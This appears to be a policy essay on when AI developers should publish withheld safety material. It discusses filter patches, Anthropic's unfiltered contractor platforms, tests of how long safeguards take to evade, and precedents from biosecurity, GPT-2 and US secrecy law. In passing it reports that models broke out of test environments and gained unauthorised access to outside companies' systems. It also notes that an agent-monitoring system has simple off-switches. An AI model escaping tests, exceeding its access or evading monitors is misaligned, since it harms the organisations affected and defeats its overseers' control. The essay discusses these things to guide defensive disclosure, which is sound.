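AI developers usually protect a model with several safeguards at once, as Anthropic did in May 2025 with a set much like the one in the worked safety case. A developer can patch one of these, replace it or add another, and the old weakness can survive in each case:

| Change | Example | How the old weakness can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Retraining the filter on the methods in the report | A small variation on a method still works |
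| Replacement | Installing a new filter | Older models or other products still use the old filter |
| Supplement | Adding monitoring around the same filter | The filter is as weak as before wherever the monitoring doesn't run |

Some changes are meant to make a filter more permissive. Anthropic retrained the biology filter on Fable 5, one of its public models, to block far fewer harmless requests. It checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful ones, so the change may have reduced safety only slightly. But if the only condition for publishing withheld material were that the filter had changed, this retraining would have met it, even though it wasn't meant to stop a known evasion method.

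A model can also remain exposed in one product after a fix in another. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and its invitation-only Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters. An evasion method that fails on Fable 5 might therefore still work on Mythos 5.

### A test for release

A better rule would make release depend on whether the withheld report still helps anyone get past the safeguards. The developer could apply it in five steps:

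1. Send the report privately to other developers whose safeguards may have the same weakness, with a date by which to check and repair them.
2. After changing the safeguard, list every route to a model, including older models, business customers, contractor platforms and internal tools.
3. Ask outside testers who have read the report to try to evade the safeguards on each route.
4. Wait 30 days after every route has passed.
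5. Repeat the tests, then publish.

The testers should do more than replay the old methods. The worked safety case measured safeguards by E(r), the time a user needs to get r requests past them. Suppose the developer's case assumes 40 days. Once Item A is public, every attacker can start from it, so each route should meet this condition:

E(r | report) ≥ E(r) assumed in the safety case

Here E(r | report) is the time needed by someone who has read the report. Suppose a patch blocks every method in Item A, but the testers adapt one of them to get past the patch in six days. The developer should keep the report secret, even though all the original methods now fail.

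Replaying a method also takes many attempts, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a method fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Even at 1%, someone who could try 200 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, so the risk depends partly on how quickly the developer bans accounts.

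Suppose the developer receives Item A on day 0, warns other developers within a week and replaces its filter on day 40. By day 50 the testers have estimated how long evasion takes on each route:

| Route | Safeguard | Time to evade after reading Item A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat assistant | New filter | 45 days | Pass |
| Business customers | New filter | 43 days | Pass |
| Older model, still in service | Old filter with added monitoring | 6 days | Fail |
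| Contractor platform | None, because of an internal setting | No time at all | Fail |

The developer could truthfully announce a new filter on day 40, but publishing Item A then would endanger two of the four routes. So the developer retires the older model and turns on the new filter for contractors. The testers confirm on day 60 that both changes worked, and the 30-day wait ends on day 90, the date given in Item A's public notice.

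The wait gives the developer time to notice if someone restores the old filter or loosens the new one. It also gives other developers more time to finish their repairs. If one of them hasn't finished by day 90, the fictional developer could publish the general findings and hold back the working methods, so that one slow company can't keep the whole report secret.

### Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap

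Anthropic had a real gap like the one on the fictional contractor platform. It first deployed models with blocking filters against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters didn't run on any traffic from the platforms that outside contractors use to give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the log of anything they would have flagged.

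Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these contractors, and many vendors couldn't have screened out someone who wanted a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check everything the contractors had typed. It could do this only because it had kept the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk:

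| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

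That conclusion is plausible, but the review was weakest for red-teamers, and Anthropic's own account suggests an attacker might have been among them. An attacker hired as a red-teamer could have asked for dangerous help as part of the job, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. Even if all 30 were harmless, up to 34 of the 378 could have been misuse, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with checking 133 million exchanges.

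Testing only Anthropic's public products would have missed the gap, because the filters were missing on the contractor platforms. Searching the logs for flagged requests would have missed it too, because the same setting had stopped the logging. To find it, a tester would have had to send a harmful request through a contractor's account and see whether anything blocked it.

When Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, the gap had been open for about nine months. Readers couldn't have known that thousands of contractors were using the models without these filters. The report didn't treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so it had no redaction about them that readers could question. Reading the full version wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap either. A hash would only have proved that the mistaken assessment hadn't been altered.

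A published list of routes might have helped. If the list had included the contractor platforms, someone at Anthropic would have had to state which filters ran on them, and if it had omitted them, a contractor who read the report could have noticed.

Anthropic fixed the gap in April and disclosed it on August 14, between 106 and 135 days later, in its next regular risk report. It also raised its February rating for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Reviewing the transcripts probably took some of that time. But once the filters were running, an earlier notice would have given attackers little help against Anthropic, and people relying on the February rating would have learned sooner that it was wrong.

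Anthropic also said that the discovery made it more likely that other similar gaps existed. thezvi thought this was the right concern, since such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. Fixing one setting doesn't rule out other gaps.

### Unknown gaps and deliberate secrets

Anthropic uses AI to monitor how its staff's AI agents behave. The public version of its August report disclosed that this monitoring misses some activity and that there are simple ways to turn it off, but only the unredacted version gave the details. ai.rud.is explains that Anthropic wanted to keep these details out of search indexes and AI training data, and considers that reasonable. The potential attacker is a model, which could learn about the weaknesses during training.

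A release trigger can work for a secret like this because Anthropic knows what it withheld and which safeguard has to improve. A trigger can't cover a gap that nobody has found, so for those gaps a developer needs a duty to correct its published safety case soon after finding an error and to say which conclusions the error affects.

Some of the monitoring weaknesses may already be candidates for release. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Before publishing a patched weakness, Anthropic should give a capable model the full description and test whether it can still evade the monitor. Future models may well train on whatever Anthropic publishes, so if the weakness came back in a later version of the monitor, its description could already be in their training data.

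Other redactions in the August report are described too vaguely for outsiders to know when a trigger for release has been met. Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its model weights and redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. If it improves one of the ten, outsiders will not know whether a caveat is now due for release.

### The botulinum sequence

Biologists have also tried withholding information until a defence was ready. In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Their tests suggested that existing antitoxins didn't work against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them publish without the gene sequence, so that nobody could use the sequence to make the toxin before a treatment was available. Science News' *Details of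 new botulinum toxin withheld* compared the case to the debate over publishing research on H5N1 bird flu.

KRCU Public Radio's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years to receive the bacteria from California. Its scientists then found that an antitoxin already in the government's emergency stockpile neutralised the toxin. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told the health news service CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin. She guessed that it might have been less potent.

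Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ended the secrecy by publishing the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the California announcement. They knew from the CDC's early results that an existing antitoxin worked, which made the release seem safe. The CDC team didn't publish its full study until June 2015, so other scientists had the sequence for six months before they could read about the experiments.

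The California team could have learned much earlier that its reason for secrecy was mistaken if someone had tested the right antitoxin. Other scientists couldn't correct the team's result at first because they had neither the sequence nor the bacteria. An AI developer could make a similar testing error by checking Item A against an outdated copy of its filter.

Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, praised the researchers for recognising the danger and the journal for publishing a redacted warning. But he argued that they should have shared the sequence confidentially with qualified scientists, who later had to work it out again. He suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or attaching "a sunset clause requiring its ultimate release". Under either arrangement, release would not have depended on the laboratory that made the original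 mistake.

### DNA screening and tiered access

Researchers led by Microsoft handled a later case better, because before publishing a weakness they had found, they brought in the people who could repair it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used AI to redesign hazardous proteins on a computer and found that the software failed to recognise thousands of the new versions.

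The researchers then worked privately with screening companies and other specialists to improve the software. Several of them, including Nicole Wheeler and Eric Horvitz, described this work in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint from December 2024. The main paper appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025, after the companies had begun using the improved software.

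The updated software still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins that the researchers thought most likely to work. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has made yet would be a significant future challenge.

The researchers published the weakness and the repair but restricted access to the sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds this material in tiers by hazard level. Scientists who want access must explain why, pass a review and sign a use agreement. This lets other specialists check the work without making the data public, much as Keim had recommended.

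The terms also allow for later declassification, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft's public summary says only that declassification will happen when appropriate. That wording may be sensible for the protein designs, which could stay dangerous however much the software improves, but it would be too vague for Item A, because nobody could show that the developer was late.

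### Whether old weaknesses help attackers find new ones

Even after a developer fixes a filter, a report on how testers evaded it could help attackers. It would show them how experts searched for weaknesses, which ideas nearly worked and how the developer tends to make repairs. Attackers could use the same approach on the next filter.

The developer can measure part of this effect by giving the new filter to two similar teams and showing Item A to only one of them. If the team with Item A needs 45 days and the other needs 46, the first team learned very little about the new filter from Item A. If the other team needs 80 days, publication would remove 35 days of protection. Item A would still pass the 40-day test, but the developer should find out which pages made the difference and consider withholding them for longer. The testers should also have every report the developer has already released,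 because some patterns may be visible only across several reports.

This experiment can't measure how much Item A would help someone attack a different company's filter, which is a good reason for caution. But other developers can also learn from the report, and events in July 2026 suggest that they need to.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this prompted a review of Anthropic's own tests. The review found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the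 earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April. Casar's office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests it would have found the incidents on its own.

Anthropic then encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, said the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. Because the incidents had happened in outside companies' test environments, Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions. Several developers may use the same testing company, so a weakness there could affect all of them.

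This is only one episode, but it is good evidence that developers learn from each other's failures. News that models had escaped from a test prompted the review, and Anthropic could search its own transcripts for similar behaviour without instructions for repeating the escape. Similarly, any developer who reads one sentence about Anthropic's filter gap can check whether an internal setting turns off its own filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed the gap partly to encourage such checks, though in August no competitor had published anything comparable.

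Publishing even the general lesson carries some risk, because Anthropic's account could give an attacker the idea of applying for a job with another developer's vendor. Developers should therefore warn each other privately first, then quickly publish the type of failure. They should share the working methods only with other developers, in private, until the methods pass the release test. Publishing the methods after that would mainly benefit independent researchers and smaller developers, who may not have received the private warning and could use the methods to judge how good the original tests were.

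The fictional developer could publish most of Item A on day 90 under these rules. It should still remove any dangerous answers the testers got from the model, because those belong with Item B, the biology questions and answers.

Item B would stay secret for now. A new treatment or better DNA screening might make some of its questions safe to publish, so the developer could record which outside defence matters for each question and, when that defence improves, check whether the question is safe to publish. Item C, the approval memo, would keep its fixed release date, but the developer could release any paragraph that describes the old filter's weakness with Item A.

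## Release after a capability has become widespread

Replacing a filter doesn't make Item B, the biology questions and answers, any safer to publish. But if attackers could already get the same help from a library or a free AI model, keeping Item B secret would protect hardly anyone. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = R(published) − R(withheld)

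Suppose an attempt to cause harm succeeds 1% of the time without Item B and 5% of the time with it, so publishing Item B would add four percentage points. A year later, someone releases a free model that provides most of the same biological information. Attempts now succeed 4.8% of the time without Item B and still 5% with it, so publication would add only 0.2 points.

The marginal risk of publishing Item B has fallen by 95%, but the world has become more dangerous because an attacker without it is now almost five times as likely to succeed as before. A developer that publishes at this point can say that secrecy has stopped helping, but not that the material is harmless.

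"Widespread" can also mean that people know something is possible, that they know how to do it, or that they have a cheap tool that does it for them. People have known since 1945 that an atomic bomb is possible, and physics students can read about the basic principle, but nobody can buy a machine that makes one. The worked safety case is about novices with less than $30,000. For them, a method that only a trained virologist could follow isn't widespread, even if it is in every university library.

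### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tested this reasoning in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model because people could use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model instead.

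OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. Over the next nine months it released the model in four sizes:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What others could do by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could train a model about as capable as this one |
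| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Larger models were already out |

In May, OpenAI said that other people's ability to replicate the model had influenced its decision. It also considered how easy each size was to use, the demand for harmless uses, and what experts thought. Meanwhile, it gave the larger versions to partners who studied misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text.

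Not all outsiders waited for OpenAI to release its full model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to people at the company and elsewhere. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduates of Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI withheld the original for more than two months after that.

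GPT-2 therefore became widespread in stages. The February announcement showed everyone that such a model was possible, and skilled people could learn much of the method from the paper. People without the skill or the $50,000 had to wait until August for a free tool.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too inaccurate to use alone. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer report on the project, describes watching for misuse between releases, which was one of the purposes of the delay.

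Even if nobody misused GPT-2, that wouldn't show whether the delay prevented any harm. The precautions may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI was also looking for misuse before it had released the largest version, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each GPT-2 model out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. But the 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, so the full model's increase over that version was 0.84, more than four times as large. A developer that always compares a release with its own previous release can make a long series of small increases without ever having to justify the total increase. It should instead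 compare each release with what people could do if it had published nothing.

Critics also objected to how OpenAI had begun the release. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that OpenAI could have handled it much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without evidence. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had adopted a staged release for a similar model.

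### What later developers kept

Developers kept the idea of giving a model to selected partners first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in 2026, but mostly dropped the expectation that everyone would eventually get the model itself. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through a service it controlled and never published the weights. This let OpenAI add filters later and ban users, neither of which works once people have their own copy.

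A staged release can also end early. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days after online access began. Anyone planning a staged release should assume that the last stage could come at any time after the first.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Without such a board, testers who publish unflattering results might worry about losing access to the next model. A developer could similarly share withheld safety evidence only with reviewers it expects to be lenient.

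### Two legal tests

American export law has a formal procedure for the argument that a buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768* covers items whose export the government controls for reasons of national security. An exporter can submit evidence of what the law calls foreign availability, an advisory committee of industry and government experts can certify it, or the bureau can begin an assessment itself. CustomsMobile's *§ 768.6* lists the four criteria, all of which the evidence has to meet. They transfer quite well to withheld AI material:

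| Criterion | In export control | For a withheld item |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from another country | Attackers can get the help now |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside American jurisdiction | The source doesn't depend on the developer |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the control ineffective | Novices can get it, not only a few specialists |
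| Comparable quality | The foreign item performs about as well | The help is as complete and reliable as the item's |

The bureau also gathers its own data and consults the Defense and State departments. According to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the Secretary of Commerce must then lift the national security control, unless the president overrides the finding. After an override, the government has to negotiate with the other countries to cut off the supply, and the control ends if it hasn't succeeded within 18 months at most. A developer that kept an item secret despite finding it elsewhere could accept a similar time limit and use that time to ask the other source to take the material down.

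Findings of foreign availability seem to be rare. In one case, a trade association for chip equipment makers asked for an assessment of certain etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon. In 2015 the government found that China could get comparable machines from a Chinese manufacturer, and lifted the control. In October 2022 it introduced much broader restrictions on supplying China's advanced chip factories, and these also covered etching machines. The government could restrict the machines again because each one was a separate sale, whereas a developer couldn't take back Item B after releasing it.

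The Department of Energy applies a different test to nuclear weapons information. When it considers classifying new information, its rule requires officials to ask whether the information is already widely known or obvious to knowledgeable observers (eCFR). Under the version printed in GPO (2013), which the department revised in 2018, officials had to ask the same question about declassification, because keeping such information secret would "cast doubt on the credibility of the classification system". They also had to release information if there was significant doubt about the need to classify it.

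The concern about credibility applies to a developer too. If it redacts facts that anyone can find in a textbook, readers will trust its other redactions less. But "knowledgeable observers" are the wrong people to ask about Item B, because a step that is obvious to a microbiologist may be what a novice is missing. The export criteria are a better model, since they depend on whether a particular buyer can get a comparable product.

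The Energy Department's test is also one consideration among several. Officials have to weigh how much publication would help another country develop a weapon and whether it would benefit the public, so information can be worth keeping out of an official document even when it is widely known.

### A condition that may never be met

Researchers sometimes tie release to an event that has little to do with how widely available a capability is. In December 2023, Daniil Boiko, Gabe Gomes and two co-authors published *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* in *Nature*. They had built Coscientist, an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and carried them out with laboratory robots. Citing safety, they wrote that they would fully release the data, code and prompts only after the US developed regulations on AI and its scientific applications. In the meantime,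 they published a simpler version of the program and let the journal's reviewers use the full version.

The authors promised to release the code once regulations had developed, but they didn't name a law, an agency or a date. President Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, a few weeks before the paper appeared, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California now has SB 53, but it is a state law about the largest models, with nothing specific on chemistry agents. Readers could therefore disagree about whether regulations have developed. Congress may never pass a law that settles the matter, so the authors could withhold the code indefinitely without breaking their promise.

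The condition is also only weakly connected to the danger. A law might restrict who may use a chemistry agent, but it wouldn't change what the code can do once someone has downloaded it. The paper states that others could reproduce its results with existing tools for building agents. If so, the case for release depended on how good those tools were, which someone could test, not on what Congress did.

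A more useful promise would have been to publish the code once a freely available agent could complete the same reactions, and to review the decision every year until then.

### Falling prices and free models

Prices give a rough idea of how quickly a capability can spread. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If a task costs C today, it will cost this much after t years at that rate:

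C / 13^t

A $1,000 task would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Its cost would fall below $1 after about two years and eight months.

The actual path is probably steeper at first. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate study, puts the overall decline at five- to tenfold a year. These differences matter less than one might expect:

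| Assumed decline | Cost of a $1,000 task after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | $200 | $40 |
| Tenfold a year | $100 | $10 |
| 13-fold a year | $77 | $6 |
| 75-fold at first, slowing steadily to 4.7-fold | $27 | $3 |

Under any of these assumptions, within two years a novice with $30,000 could afford to do the task hundreds of times, so a developer shouldn't rely on the price of computing to keep a capability out of reach for long.

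The other useful number is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, trail the best proprietary ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a proprietary model had first reached Kimi's score on a general index 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

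The gap may be wider for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the leading proprietary models from six or seven months earlier, though some scores came from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute compared models on 70 narrow hacking tasks and found that two open-weight models trailed by four and five months. In the institute's 2025 tests, the gap had been six to ten months.

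These figures don't support a fixed timetable, such as publishing Item B six months after launch, because neither measures dangerous capability directly. Epoch's price estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. One includes PhD-level biology, but answering its multiple-choice questions is quite different from helping a novice grow a pathogen. The estimate also covers only scores that some model has already reached, so it doesn't apply to tasks that no model can yet do.

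A general index has a similar problem, because a model can match a rival's total score by being better at coding, even if it is worse at biology. The model's developer may also have removed hazardous biology from the training data. For physical weapons, AI is only part of the cost. An attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and the cost of these doesn't fall 13-fold every year.

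The developer can use the figures to decide when to check whether a capability has become widespread. If open-weight models catch up in three to seven months, the annual review proposed for Item B could come long after the situation has changed. The developer could instead check whenever a new model becomes the most capable open-weight model.

### What confirmation adds

Even if everything in Item B is already on the internet, publishing it could help an attacker, because the developer would be confirming which of many scattered claims are true. Suppose an attacker has found five recipes, only one of which works, and each takes three months to try. Finding the right one would take nine months on average, but only three if the developer's publication showed which recipe works.

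The US executive order on classification allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that they don't reveal separately. The US Energy Department also tells people with access to nuclear secrets not to comment on the accuracy of classified information that has appeared in public.

In 1979 the US government showed how hard that advice can be to follow. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government persuaded a judge to block it, but officials had to argue in court that the article contained real secrets, which publicly confirmed that Morland had got important things right. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter by someone else containing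 much of the same information.

Item B would confirm a lot because experts chose its questions to cover the stages of causing harm. Even without answers, the list would show a novice what they need to find out. It would therefore be misleading for the developer to test an open-weight model by counting how many of the questions it answers correctly, because a real novice wouldn't have the questions. A model that answers 90% of them correctly might still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

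A fairer test would give two groups of novices the same goal, free models and internet access, but give Item B to only one group. For safety, the goal could be a harmless task that needs similar skills, with a matching set of harmless questions. If both groups did equally well, the confirmation would be of little use to novices. The test would be slow and expensive. A harmless substitute might also miss what makes the real task hard, so the developer should treat a close result as a reason to wait.

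### When every company points to the others

The marginal risk argument can also become circular. If three developers hold similar material, each may reason that publishing would add little risk because the other two will publish soon. All three then publish material that none of them had to release.

OpenAI's reasoning in 2019 came close to this when it counted the "likelihood and timing of future replication and publication by others" among its factors. Such predictions are easy to make and hard for outsiders to check. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The company says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective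 than the other developer's. Those conditions help, but two companies with the same clause could still lower their standards in turn, each staying slightly ahead of the other.

Sometimes other developers have already released models with the same capability. A 2026 Lawfare article agreed with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it was too late to limit AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Open-weight models were already extremely useful for such work. A developer would have a weak case for withholding an ordinary hacking exercise on the grounds that its model was unusually capable.

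The export criteria suggest how to tell a real change in availability from a circular one. The developer should count only what attackers can get today, not what competitors might publish. It should exclude any source that relied on the developer's own releases, or that published because it expected the developer to publish. It should compare the whole item, so that nobody can split it into parts that each look negligible.

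Only sources that are hard to withdraw should count. A company that sells cheap access to an unfiltered model could later add a filter, leaving Item B as the easiest source. Copies of an open-weight model will stay in circulation whatever its maker does.

### Applying the trigger to Item B

The developer could apply these rules separately to each question in Item B, which might contain 64 questions. When a new model becomes the most capable open-weight model, the developer runs it on its own computers so that no outside company sees the questions. Questions that the model can't answer stay secret. For the rest, experts look for an independent public source and judge whether a novice would have known to ask.

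Suppose 20 questions pass. Before publishing any of them, the developer should stop using them as a test, because the staff who build the filter will be able to see them. Future models might also learn the answers in training and look more dangerous than they are. The developer would also check the 20 as a group, because together they might reveal a sequence of steps that no single question does. If so, it could publish the questions without answers, or only the topics they cover.

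The 20 released questions may not be typical of the full 64, because of how the developer picked them. A model adds danger when it gives people help that they can't get elsewhere, so a capability trigger releases the questions that best show this danger last. If the 20 look easy, the original test might have been too easy, or the hard questions might all be among the other 44. Hashes prove that the 20 are genuine but can't show whether they are typical. The developer could publish a count of the remaining questions by topic and difficulty, and let a cleared official check a random sample.

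Some of the 44 may never become safe to release. A weapon recipe that no textbook prints and no free model can explain could stay dangerous for the foreseeable future, and it would be good if the condition for releasing it were never met. The developer's yearly justification for keeping such items secret should include the result of the latest check.

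## Who decides on release and who can extend the delay

Requiring the developer to justify keeping Item B secret every year is only useful if failing to do so has a consequence. The rule could keep the biology questions secret until somebody decides to release them, or it could let the secrecy expire unless somebody renews it.

Whether secrecy continues or lapses by default matters because reviewers rarely check every redaction. Suppose a developer has 100 old redactions, of which 70 are now harmless and 30 are still dangerous, and its staff have time to check 40 at random. On average, they find 28 harmless passages and 12 dangerous ones. If secrecy continues by default, the developer publishes those 28, and the other 42 harmless passages stay secret because nobody checked them. If secrecy lapses by default, the developer publishes all 70 harmless passages, along with 18 unchecked dangerous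 ones.

A lapse rule suits Item C, the approval memo, because publishing it by mistake would do little damage, but such a rule would be reckless for Item B.

### Three rules with time limits

The 25-year limit on secrecy for US government records is, at least on paper, a lapse rule, meaning that secrecy ends unless someone decides to extend it. Three other US rules limit how long secrecy can last without a new decision.

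The Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about their chemicals, and lets them claim some of it as confidential. In 2016 Congress amended the Act so that most of these claims expire after ten years. The first reached that limit on June 22, 2026. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) sets out the procedure. The agency must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires. To get an extension, the company must request it at least 30 days before the claim expires and show why it still needs secrecy. EPA can then grant up to ten more years. If the company doesn't ask in time, EPA can publish the information without further notice.

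Confidentiality for each chemical's identity has a single expiry date, counted from the first approved claim. A company can't get a later date by filing the same claim again. Similarly, a redacted passage should keep its original release date when a later risk report reuses it.

Other parts of the procedure favour secrecy. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a presentation for companies, explains that EPA must review every extension request. But a company can rely on the justification it gave ten years earlier, except for chemical identities. If EPA is late with its warning or its review, the information stays secret until the agency completes that step.

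EPA (2026) released its first public list of expiring claims in April, with 294 claims on it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026). Another law firm, Steptoe, expects the expiry dates to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027 (*EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*). The rule is too new for anyone to know how often EPA will refuse an extension.

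A company can also sue to stop EPA from disclosing its information. In one case, a judge ordered EPA to hand over about 84 unredacted chemical filings by March 23, 2026, under an order protecting their confidentiality. The chemical company Arkema sued separately to prevent the disclosure of its own filings. EPA missed the deadline and asked the judge to put the disclosure order on hold.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets a shorter limit on how long it protects details that could help someone attack the power grid or other energy infrastructure. Under FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), a company that wants this protection must justify it, propose how long it should last and supply a redacted public version. The protection lasts up to five years unless the CEII Coordinator renews it. Even after it lapses, the commission keeps the material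 secret until the Coordinator decides to remove the CEII label.

FERC's rule gives people better access during the delay. Someone with a particular need for the material can request it under a non-disclosure agreement, and can appeal to the commission's General Counsel if the Coordinator refuses. FERC's *CEII Filing Guide* warns companies not to use the CEII label for information that poses no risk of attack.

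The third rule covers gag orders. The FBI uses national security letters to demand customer records from businesses such as banks and internet companies, and nearly always forbids the recipient from revealing the demand. No court approves the gag order in advance. The Intercept (2015) reported an official announcement that the FBI would "presumptively terminate" these orders three years after opening a full investigation or when the investigation closed, whichever came first. The FBI could keep an order in place only by justifying it again. Congress also required periodic reviews that year.

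EFF sued for data on the outcomes of the reviews. Between February 2016 and September 2017, the FBI reviewed 11,874 gag orders under a rule that presumed secrecy would end. It lifted 760 of them (6.4%) and kept the other 11,114.

Some of those investigations may well have remained sensitive, and the data don't show how many. But the FBI was reviewing its own orders, using the same test it had used to impose them, whether disclosure "may result in" one of several harms, so an agent was likely to reach the same conclusion again. The procedures also require at most two reviews, so an order still in force after an investigation ends can last forever.

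Many recipients of national security letters didn't publish them even after the FBI lifted the nondisclosure orders. California's SB 53 may have a similar result, since it lets the developer decide whether to publish withheld material later.

| Secret | Time limit | Who can extend it | If the deadline passes without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential chemical information | Ten years | EPA, if the company asks | Secrecy ends if the company didn't ask, but continues if EPA is late |
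| Energy infrastructure details | Up to five years | FERC's CEII Coordinator | Secrecy continues |
| National security letters | Reviews at three years and at the end of the investigation | The FBI | Secrecy continues |

Withholding actually lapses only under the chemical rule, and only when the company stays silent. An AI developer that adopted an expiry date would need to state what happens if it misses the date and what happens if the reviewer does.

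### Appeals to a panel

People outside government can also challenge secrecy through mandatory declassification review, which lets anyone ask an agency to review a particular classified record. If the agency refuses to release it, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose office is run by ISOO. The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can add a voting member when a case involves its information. The panel needs only a majority to decide, so an agency that wants to keep a record secret can't block its release alone.

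Unredacted gives the panel's record from 1996 to fiscal year 2015, and ISOO gives the figures for 2024:

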